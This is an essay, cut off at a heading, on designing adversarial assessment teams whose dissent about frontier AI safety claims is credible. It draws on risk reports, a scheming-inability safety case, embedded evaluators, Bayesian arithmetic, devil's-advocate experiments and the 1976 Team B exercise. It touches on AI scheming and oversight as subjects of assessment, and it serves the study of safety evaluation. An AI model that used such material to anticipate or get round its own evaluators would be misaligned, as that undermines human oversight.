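# How to design adversarial assessment teams for frontier AI models so that their dissent is credible

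## What an adversarial assessment team does and what makes its dissent credible

An adversarial assessment team looks for reasons why an AI developer's claims about the safety of a model may be wrong. The team's sponsor, which commissions the work, may be the developer, the developer's board, a regulator or a government institute. The team assesses frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers make specific claims about the risks of these models, for example that the chance of a catastrophe from a given model is very low. The team tries to find where such a claim fails, and dissents if it thinks it has found a flaw.

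Many of these claims appear in risk reports, in which developers publish arguments and evidence about how much risk their models pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a pilot report in the summer of 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed it. METR (2025) summarised the report as claiming that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now writes such reports every three to six months. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, each is to set out the threat models (the routes by which harm could come about), the evidence, the mitigations and a review of past decisions. Anthropic promises only to work towards comprehensive public review by outsiders.

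A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is more formal than a risk report. Google DeepMind made one about scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both a high level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm this way. It ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that current models fall short on both. Because the steps are explicit, a critic can give a specific reason, called a defeater, why one of them would fail. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) marked their defeaters directly on a diagram of DeepMind's argument. Safety cases are still new to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026)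 lists no formally peer-reviewed work on alignment safety cases, which argue that a model's aims are the ones its developers intended.

### Who does the assessing

Some teams sit inside the developer. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for example, reviewed the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic shared a draft of that review with METR (2026), which was reviewing the same report from outside. An internal team can usually see more than anyone else, but it works for the company whose claim it is testing. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly argues that a developer that writes its own safety case is prone to confirmation bias and has conflicting incentives.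 The external review it describes found concerns serious enough to change how widely decision-makers could apply the case.

Governments have also built assessment teams. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after their release and can draw on national security information that private evaluators lack. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute judged the science too new for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, but thought the tests good enough to check particular claims.

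The remaining assessors are private organisations, many of them nonprofits. In the autumn of 2026 some became embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably and limit what each team can find.

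### Two jobs that go by the name of red teaming

People use "red teaming" for two jobs. One is to attack the model. Testers prompt it, train it further or give it tools, and try to bring out behaviour that its developer wants to prevent. The other is to attack the argument that the model is safe. The team reads the risk report or safety case and checks whether each step follows, whether the evidence measures what the developer thinks it measures, and whether the document leaves out a route to harm.

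Attacking the argument is closer to what "red teaming" used to mean. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners and observed three public red-teaming events. They trace the practice to the military and cybersecurity, where a red team looks for problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system". A US Army handbook on red teaming has also gone by the name of applied critical thinking. With generative AI, the practice has narrowed mostly to prompting an existing model and recording what goes wrong. Singh and colleagues value this prompting but want red teams to examine the organisation that builds the model as well.

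CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop it held on AI testing in December 2024 that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that none does. If testers spend two weeks on a model and fail to make it misbehave, that result supports a safety claim only on the assumption that they would have found a problem had there been one. That assumption depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out what a model can do before measuring it. The AI Security Institute has written that it has a long way to go before it could claim to come near the ceiling that a well-motivated actor would reach.

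An adversarial assessment team, in the sense used here, mainly examines the argument, including whether the premise holds, but it still needs the attackers' results. In the DeepMind example, a tester who gets a much better stealth score out of a model removes a piece of the evidence. A reviewer of the argument would ask instead whether the eleven tests of situational awareness cover the kinds of awareness that matter, or whether a model could do severe harm with less stealth than DeepMind assumed. OpenAI has given its embedded assessors both kinds of work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging, while Transluce will go through OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see what they miss.

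### Dissent on the conclusion and dissent on the support

A team can object to a claim itself or to the evidence the developer offers for it. Dissent on the conclusion means the team thinks the claim is false, or unproven, on all the available evidence, as in "the risk from this model is not very low". Dissent on the support means the team thinks the developer's evidence does not establish the claim, whether or not the claim is true, as in "a small staff survey cannot show that the risk is very low".

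METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how a team can accept a conclusion and still dissent from the case made for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model internally. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had come in since the model's release, including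 METR's own tests, but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

Dissent on the conclusion is a reason for the sponsor to hold the model back or add safeguards, while dissent on the support is a reason to get better evidence. How urgently the sponsor needs that evidence depends on what else it knows. A reader who ignores the distinction can misread the February review either as a finding that Opus 4.6 was dangerous or as a clean pass.

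Reviewers may also agree with one claim and doubt another. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, which would leave a claim that they had not crossed it unproven. In both of these reviews, the reviewers agreed that the overall risk was low, so neither shows how the process would hold up if a reviewer concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to keep running.

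### When a dissent carries information

As a working criterion, a dissent is credible to the extent that the team would have said something else had the evidence been different. The team can learn the truth about a model only through evidence, so a verdict that does not depend on the evidence cannot depend on the truth either, however expert the team is.

The February review does reasonably well here, since METR stated what it would have concluded from the report alone and what changed its mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. One commentator's account is thin evidence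 of what a team expected, but if it is accurate, the team had not settled its answer in advance.

The criterion has a simple mathematical form. The likelihood ratio of a dissent is how much more often the team dissents when the claim is wrong than when it is right:

likelihood ratio = P(dissent, given that the claim is wrong) ÷ P(dissent, given that the claim is right)

Bayes' rule then says how far a dissent should move the sponsor:

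odds that the claim is wrong after the dissent = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the sponsor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be wrong and 900 right. Team A dissents from 90% of the wrong claims and 85% of the right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. That makes 90 dissents from wrong claims and 765 from right ones, so the claim is wrong in only about 10.5% of the cases where Team A dissents. The sponsor learns almost nothing from Team A's dissent because the team dissents from right claims nearly as often as from wrong ones.

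Team B dissents from 60% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. With 100 wrong claims and 900 right ones, it dissents from 60 of the wrong claims and 45 of the right ones, so about 57% of its dissents are correct. Team B misses four times as many wrong claims as team A, but when it dissents, the sponsor goes from thinking the claim is probably right to thinking it is more likely wrong than right.

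Team C never dissents. It is silent on all 100 wrong claims and all 900 right ones, so a claim it doesn't object to still has a 10% chance of being wrong. The sponsor learns no more from this team than from one that objects to everything. Assessment teams fail mainly because their members decided on their objections before they began or could never have objected.

The table adds a fourth team, D, which dissents very rarely. All the rates are invented for illustration. Estimating a real team's rates requires testing it on cases where the answer is known.

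| Team | Dissents when the claim is wrong | Dissents when the claim is right | Likelihood ratio of a dissent | Chance the claim is wrong after a dissent | Chance the claim is wrong after no dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4.5% |
| C | 0% | 0% | undefined | never arises | 10% |
| D | 6% | 0.5% | 12 | 57% | 9.5% |

Team D's dissent is as informative as team B's because the ratio is the same. But its approval gives little information, because the team fails to object to 94 of every 100 wrong claims. A sponsor who wants to rely on a team's approval as well as its objections therefore needs to know both rates, not just their ratio.

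The sponsor's initial confidence matters too. If the sponsor had thought the claim 99% likely to be right, a dissent from team B would raise the chance that it was wrong from 1% to about 11%. For a claim about catastrophe, that may well be enough to act on, even though the claim is still probably true.

The same arithmetic applies when a team disputes the support for a claim, but the proposition is now that the evidence is insufficient. A team that calls every survey too small and every test unrepresentative has a ratio close to 1, because nearly every study has such flaws.

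A sponsor's description of the job sometimes already leans towards team C. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to" claims about safety, although OpenAI also wanted them to protect against blind spots. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which assessors verify or falsify a developer's claims, which at least leaves room for a negative answer.

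### Being informative and being seen as legitimate

The likelihood ratio concerns what a sponsor ought to believe, not whether the developer, a regulator or the public will accept the result. These groups cannot see the team's error rates, so they consider whether the process was fair, whether the assessors disclosed their interests, and whether others can check the reasons. A dissent that does well on these counts has legitimacy. The AI Security Institute expects third-party evaluations to have legitimacy because evaluators are independent and free of conflicts of interest. That is reasonable, but it is the institute's own judgement and not a measured result. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure of financial relationships and giving the company a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*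 discloses that METR takes no payment for its assessments but does receive model access and tokens (credit for running the models) from companies.

A dissent can be informative even when outsiders can't easily check it. In its October assessment at Anthropic, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. With little evidence to examine, readers can learn a lot from the assessment only if they already trust METR.

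A panel can also be legitimate but uninformative. A panel with flawless disclosures and published minutes would look like a safeguard, but if it lacked the access or skill to notice a problem, it would behave like team C.

The two properties also affect each other. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR was right to disclose this, and readers can discount the post accordingly. But a developer that can block publication can also make a dissent less likely to reach the public when a claim is wrong, so the absence of a published dissent is weaker evidence that the claim is right. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported a wider worry among researchers that developers could sway independent reviews by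 limiting publication and controlling access.

A sponsor needs a team that is both informative and legitimate. An uninformative team doesn't improve the sponsor's decision. If the team lacks legitimacy, the developer can easily dismiss a correct dissent as partisan, and outsiders have no good reason to take the team's side.

### Doubts about the practice

Critics of adversarial assessment object that it is expensive and slow, and that it may be done for show. Thorough assessments take a lot of skilled labour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for its quickest round of tests and several weeks for its deepest. The model may change in that time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.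 METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. The most serious objection is that assessment may be done for show, because a team that exists for that purpose will seldom dissent. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that OpenAI's embedded assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Assessments with narrow access still have value, because the problems they find are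 real. But the team will notice fewer wrong claims, so OpenAI should expect outsiders to give a clean result correspondingly little weight.

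## Choosing the members

A sponsor who wants someone to argue against a safety claim can either assign a person with no particular doubts or recruit people who already doubt the claim.

An assigned critic is usually called a devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587, when it began appointing an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and abolished the traditional version in 1983. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, describes a later case in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). When Mother Teresa became a candidate, the Church invited the essayist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and meant it, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it looked harder at the evidence after hearing him.

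Assigning someone to act as a critic is easier than recruiting someone who already disagrees. The sponsor can pick anyone competent, doesn't have to let an opponent onto the team, and can hope that colleagues won't resent objections they know are part of the job. Psychologists have tested whether assigned critics are as effective as real dissenters.

### Experiments on assigned and genuine dissent

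In the first of two studies that Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, groups of four, separated by partitions and communicating only by computer, had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. They could choose among eight bands, rising in steps of $75,000, and everyone began below $150,000, as the researchers expected from pretests. The researchers had scripted the messages each participant saw from the others. In some groups, all the others agreed with the participant. In other groups, one of them argued for a high award as her own opinion. In the remaining groups, she made the same arguments, but the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

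Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the genuine dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their initial view, so the devil's advocate had, if anything, hardened their opinions.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates are less useful than genuine dissenters because the group doesn't know what they really believe. It compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view the group did not know, one known to disagree with what she argued, and one known to agree with it. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the groups with a genuine dissenter produced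 more solutions, and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did no better than one another. Even the advocate known to believe her argument did not help, though she used the same words as the genuine dissenter, so asking her to play the part was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with someone who is playing a part, since they can't change that person's mind.

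Both studies measured what individuals thought or listed after reading a script, and Nemeth's magazine account of them gives no sample sizes. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that reading a dissenting opinion may differ from discussing it in a group, and that more creative solutions are not necessarily better.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) had 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations hold discussions in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, while others split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate at keeping groups from mainly looking for information that supported the option they already preferred. The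 researchers traced an important part of this effect to how confident people were.

A later experiment found some benefit in assigning a critic. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, this tendency fell in groups that had both disagreement and a devil's advocate. The role may therefore help a group that already contains real doubt, perhaps because it gives the doubt a regular place in the discussion.

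Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested directly whether disagreement leads groups to the right answer. They asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. No member could see this alone, because the researchers gave each of them only part of the information. When all three members began by favouring the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the best one. When members disagreed at the start and none of them favoured the best candidate, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose that candidate. When they disagreed and one of them favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did.

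Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts, against 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences and chose without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups with one dissenter found the answer about as often (44%) as groups whose three members all favoured different candidates (43%), so an assessment team may not need a member for every opinion. However, the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random, and in an earlier experiment of this type, run by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, groups with built-in disagreement did no better than the others.

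Research also supports assigned advocates. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier studies found devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry better than relying on experts without organised conflict. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose a rival plan. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either technique made better recommendations than their average member would have made alone, whereas groups that simply sought consensus did not. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a problem in which each member held a different clue. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which the researchers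 thought could make a decision harder to carry out.

These results are mostly compatible with Nemeth's because the comparisons differ. The favourable studies mostly compared a devil's advocate with consensus or free discussion, while Nemeth's studies and the 2002 experiment with employees compared one with real disagreement. A sponsor can reasonably conclude that an assigned critic is usually better than none and that a genuine doubter is better still. Nemeth's finding that the devil's advocate hardened opinions is the main reason to doubt that an assigned critic is usually better than none.

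### How far the experiments carry over to expert teams

The percentages almost certainly don't carry over to people who review a risk report, who work on it for weeks and have professional reputations to protect. Most of these experiments used a short task with little at stake, and in the pilot study the researchers knew the answer. Not all the participants were students. The 2002 experiment used working people, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers over time, but in a laboratory.

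The pilot experiment resembles an assessment in one important way, since in both, no single person has all the relevant facts. On an assessment team, one member might know that the developer's testers spent too little time on elicitation, and another might know that a harmful task takes less skill than the developer assumed. Each fact may look minor until someone combines them, and groups that disagree seem to spend longer doing this.

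The experiments may mislead a sponsor in other ways. Their dissenters sat in the group that made the decision, whereas an assessment team often sends a document to a sponsor who decides elsewhere, and a sincere objection may be less stimulating on paper. The scripted studies also gave both kinds of critic identical arguments, so they did not test the work of finding arguments, which is most of what an assessment team does. An assigned critic probably does worse at this work than the experiments suggest. According to Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, a devil's advocate has little to gain from pressing the case and so often fails to do it.

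A sponsor who can't find real doubters can at least demand more than a few objections at a meeting. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Schlitz), an interview, Nemeth describes how Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, spends several days after deciding to buy a stock writing a memo on why the decision is wrong. The memo has to stand up to questioning. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to genuine dissent as a group without a dissenter can get.

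### Devil's advocates in intelligence after the October 1973 war

Intelligence services have faced the same choice. In October 1973, American agencies gave no clear warning before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. On the morning the war began, the Central Intelligence Bulletin still reported that neither side seemed intent on starting one. William Colby, who headed the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, thought the failure came more from misreading the evidence than from lacking it. He asked for "an automatic challenge" to the consensus.

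His staff began to experiment with devil's advocates almost at once. In January 1974 Daniel Graham, the general who ran the staff, had one of his officers play the part at a meeting of China analysts. He suggested that estimates which had passed unanimously year after year might include an annex with a dissent clearly labelled as artificial. But when the staff interviewed senior managers for a proposal that November, most opposed a permanent post. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no grounds to accept. In its study, the staff also admitted that the options managers would accept were generally those least likely to have any real effect.

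George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for the main intelligence estimates, made the strongest objection. He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. A devil's advocate with standing orders to oppose every consensus will dissent whether the consensus is right or wrong, so the fact that she dissents is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). A sponsor can usefully ask her for the best case against a claim, but learns nothing by asking whether she disagrees.

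Richard Shryock, whose division wrote the study, thought the challenger should be someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the current intelligence. He valued a different perspective more than superior knowledge. In February 1975 Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or would have serious consequences if wrong. There is no record that Colby acted on it.

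After the 1973 war surprised it, Israel set up a devil's advocate office within its military intelligence. Israeli intelligence still failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 2023, although one failure doesn't show how useful the office had been before. In the United States, the idea came back in smaller forms. In 1977 the CIA appointed a panel of three people with long careers in government, the military and academia to review its major products. In 1982 the CIA asked the panel about devil's advocacy, and the panel called the record mixed and recommended trying the technique on one or two subjects. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director ordered the creation of a "red cell" to write unconventional analyses, and the Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate post.

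### Team B

The best-known attempt to use genuine doubters in intelligence is the Team B exercise of 1976. The request for it came from outside the agencies, and there is no sign that it grew out of the proposal Colby had left on his desk, although Graham took part in both. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Many opponents of détente, the policy of easing relations with the Soviet Union, thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. Colby put the board off by promising that the next annual estimate of Soviet forces would address its concerns. The board asked again in the spring of 1976, and George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

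The exercise had three parts, on Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. In each part, a Team A of government analysts already working on the estimate and a Team B of outsiders studied the same secret data. Bush and a committee of the advisory board, which had asked for the second opinion, chose the outsiders.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the panel on objectives. Its other members included Paul Nitze, William Van Cleave, Paul Wolfowitz and Graham, who had by then retired from the Army. The panel's report acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006), a critical history by a scholar of argument and debate, notes that several members came from the Committee on the Present Danger, which had campaigned for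 a harder line in the Cold War. Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, called the exercise a "kangaroo court" of critics who all had one point of view.

The panel concluded that earlier estimates had "substantially misperceived the motivations behind Soviet strategic programs" and had therefore consistently understated the threat. It gave less weight to hard evidence of Soviet capabilities and more to its own view of Soviet intentions, which led to much higher forecasts of military spending, bomber production and anti-missile capability.

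The panel's treatment of submarine detection shows how it handled evidence. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union could detect submarines by means other than sound. The panel suggested this could mean that such systems were already in use. Finding the systems would also have supported the panel's view, so no result of the search could have counted against it. This part of the dissent therefore carried almost no information, however sincere the members were.

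Some of the panel's forecasts were inaccurate. The panel thought the Soviet Union would probably build the Backfire bomber in large numbers, perhaps 500 by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235 that year. The panel also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding when, according to Mitchell, the Soviet empire was already crumbling.

Team B's conduct made things worse. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official, said Pipes and Nitze ridiculed and browbeat middle-level analysts, and he compared the contest to a high school team playing professionals. Stansfield Turner, who became the CIA's director in 1977, thought Team A had gone to extremes in self-defence because it knew Team B would do the same. Members of Team B also leaked secret material to the press before the exercise was complete. Under the debate rules Mitchell judges the exercise by, an outside judge should decide only after hearing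 both sides, but the leaks led to an earlier verdict.

The exercise has had defenders. Pipes maintained that the CIA's analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and that counting missiles would not correct this error. The defence analyst Frank Gaffney called for a new Team B in 1990, as did the columnist William Safire in 1994. In 1996 Wolfowitz said that two strongly argued positions, each with its facts and evidence, serve policymakers better than a document with the disagreement taken out. Pipes had a point about capabilities and intentions, and Wolfowitz made a good case for showing the disagreement. But neither argument requires a panel whose members all lean the same way, and neither makes the panel's forecasts more accurate.

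The other two B teams, on air defences and missile accuracy, worked collaboratively with their opposite numbers and attracted no publicity. Their technical questions were narrower, and someone who disputed a missile's accuracy could point to data that the other side also accepted. But the panel on objectives also had unusually partisan members and a broader subject than the military issue first proposed, so three panels are too few to show that outsiders can challenge technical claims productively but not claims about intentions. Teams that work well together can also be wrong. The safest lesson for an AI assessment is to pay more attention to balance when the claim is harder to check. For example, balance needs more attention when the claim is that a model has no hidden goals, which resembles the question given to Pipes's panel, than when the claim is that it cannot complete a particular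 task, which resembles the question about missile accuracy.

In 2005, the commission that reviewed American intelligence on Iraq's weapons wanted more groups that were allowed to be contrarian. But it said they must not simply take a harder line, a flaw it saw in the Team B exercise.

### Why a known sceptic can still be useful

A verdict that goes against a person's known lean is more informative, so a sponsor would lose useful information by avoiding people with strong views, as Team B might suggest doing. Suppose a researcher known to be sceptical of developers' safety claims dissents from 95% of wrong claims and 50% of right ones. Of the same 1,000 claims as before, 10% of them wrong, she dissents from 95 wrong ones and 450 right ones. After her dissent, the chance that the claim is wrong is 95 ÷ 545, or about 17%. The rise from 10% is small because she objects to half of all sound claims.

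Her agreement is much more informative. She agrees with 5 of the wrong claims and 450 of the right ones, so after she agrees the chance that the claim is wrong is 5 ÷ 455, or about 1%, roughly a ninth of the sponsor's earlier estimate. When Team B in the earlier table did not object, the chance fell only to 4.5%, even though Team B's dissents were much more informative than hers.

The reverse holds for someone who tends to trust developers, whose dissent is more informative than his agreement. Suppose he dissents from 40% of wrong claims and 1% of right ones. If a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, his agreement lowers that chance to about 6%, and his dissent raises it to about 82%. A sponsor could put both people on a team, ask for their verdicts separately, and combine them. The rates here are invented, and combining the verdicts assumes that the two people make their mistakes independently.

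| Verdicts | How often, out of 1,000 claims | Chance that the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both dissent | about 43 | 89% |
| Only the sceptic dissents | about 503 | 11% |
| Only the trusting reviewer dissents | about 7 | 31% |
| Neither dissents | about 449 | 0.7% |

In about half of cases, the two members disagree in the predictable way, and their verdicts only move the sponsor's estimate from 10% to 11%. The sponsor then has to look at their reasons. It learns a lot when they agree, but the gain would be smaller in practice because two people who read the same documents will often make the same mistake.

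A sceptic's agreement adds weight to a claim only if she is able to agree and has had the access and time to find a flaw. A sceptic who dissents from every claim, like Carver's permanent devil's advocate, can't add that weight. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low. Their agreement deserves extra weight if they are more inclined than most experts to worry about catastrophic risks, but nobody has measured whether they are.

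### A selection procedure

The claim determines which skills the team needs, so the sponsor should start by breaking it into the steps that support it and writing down who could tell whether each step is sound. To raise the objections that METR made to Anthropic's February report, for example, a team would need someone who designs surveys and someone who knows how research at a developer works. Checking how capable the model is takes someone good at elicitation. On a small team, such as the six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, members will have to cover more than one of these skills. The team can't dissent from a step that none of its members can judge, so the sponsor should either find another member or say openly that the team didn't examine that step.

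Both sides should then nominate people. The developer can name experts whose criticism it would take seriously, and its known critics can do the same. Each side may comment on the other's nominees, but neither should have a veto, since it could use one to remove everyone likely to disagree with it. The sponsor chooses from the nominees, unless the sponsor is the developer. In that case its board or an outside body should choose, because otherwise one side controls both lists. The sponsor should look for people who disagree about the claim, which varied backgrounds don't guarantee. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth cites presidential cabinets that are mixed by sex and ethnicity but chosen for loyalty. Seniority needs some balance too, given what happened to the analysts who faced Nitze.

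Before the members read the developer's argument, each should write down how likely they think it is that the claim is wrong, and what evidence would move them in either direction. The sponsor can compare these notes with what the members have said in public. If a sceptic starts at 60% and ends at 5%, the sponsor learns far more than it would from the final figure alone. It is also useful to know that a member can't name any evidence that would change her mind. The members shouldn't show each other their notes at the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe how groups tend to bargain over their members' initial preferences instead of pooling what they know, and exchanging numbers early encourages that. People may feel bound to a figure they have written down, so the sponsor should say plainly that it expects figures to change.

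The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, treat strong opinions differently from conflicts of interest when they appoint committees. A conflict of interest, usually a financial one, keeps someone off a committee unless it is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it. A strong view is not normally disqualifying, and the Academies try to balance it with other views, but they do exclude people who are so committed to a position that they won't consider contrary evidence. An assessment team can use the same rule to accept a researcher who has written that a developer's safety claims are weak, while normally excluding one who holds shares in the developer or its competitor. Contracts, grants and free model access raise harder questions, which belong in the discussion of the team's pay and protection.

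Finally, the sponsor should publish the list before the work begins, with each member's expertise, declared interests and nominator, and leave time for comment. The Academies post provisional committee members for public comment. Outsiders may know of a conflict of interest or a missing skill that the sponsor has overlooked, and it is much easier to replace a member at this stage than to defend a finished report. The statements of prior views can stay sealed until the team reports, so that nobody lobbies the members whose minds seem easiest to change. If the sponsor can't name someone for security reasons, it can still publish that person's field, nominating side and declared interests.

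### How a bad selection shows

The sponsor can spot some bad selections before the work starts. If every member's written estimate falls on the same side of the developer's, or if a stranger could predict the verdict from the list of names, readers will learn little more from the team's report. A team with no doubters is as bad as one with nobody who could be persuaded. A team of the developer's nominees with one person assigned to disagree looks adversarial but will probably behave like the team in the earlier example that never dissents.

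Other signs appear once the team is working. Members who have settled on an objection tend to explain away evidence against it, as the panel on Soviet objectives did with the missing submarine detectors. The sponsor can test for this by asking what the team would have concluded if a particular result had been the opposite. The team may also drift from the claim to a general attack on the institution that made it. The CIA's official history criticizes the 1976 panel for dropping the agreed formula and writing a critique of a decade of earlier estimates. That critique may have been useful, but it didn't answer the question the sponsor had asked.

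A team that could never have objected is hard to detect because it causes no trouble. Its members comment mostly on wording, rarely ask for data the developer didn't offer, and don't change their estimates much. A good team assessing a sound claim might look much the same from outside. The difference is whether the members had the skills and disposition to find a flaw if there had been one. The expertise list and the sealed estimates give the sponsor some evidence of that.

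## Writing the mandate: question, access, publication and redaction

A sponsor that has chosen a balanced team can still decide the result by setting the team's terms. It can ask a question that has only one likely answer, withhold the records that might change that answer, or keep the report private. The sponsor and the team should settle these matters in a written agreement, the mandate, and sign it before the team sees any evidence.

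In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what evaluators wanted from such agreements. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the open letter when it appeared. It asks evaluators to be independent of the companies they assess and open about their methods and terms. It asks each company to embed several organisations with different views, give evaluators the access of highly privileged employees, and not retaliate against them. Several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these conditions. The Forum had already defined operating conditions in a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other teams do the same, readers will find it easier to compare assessments.

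### The agreements so far

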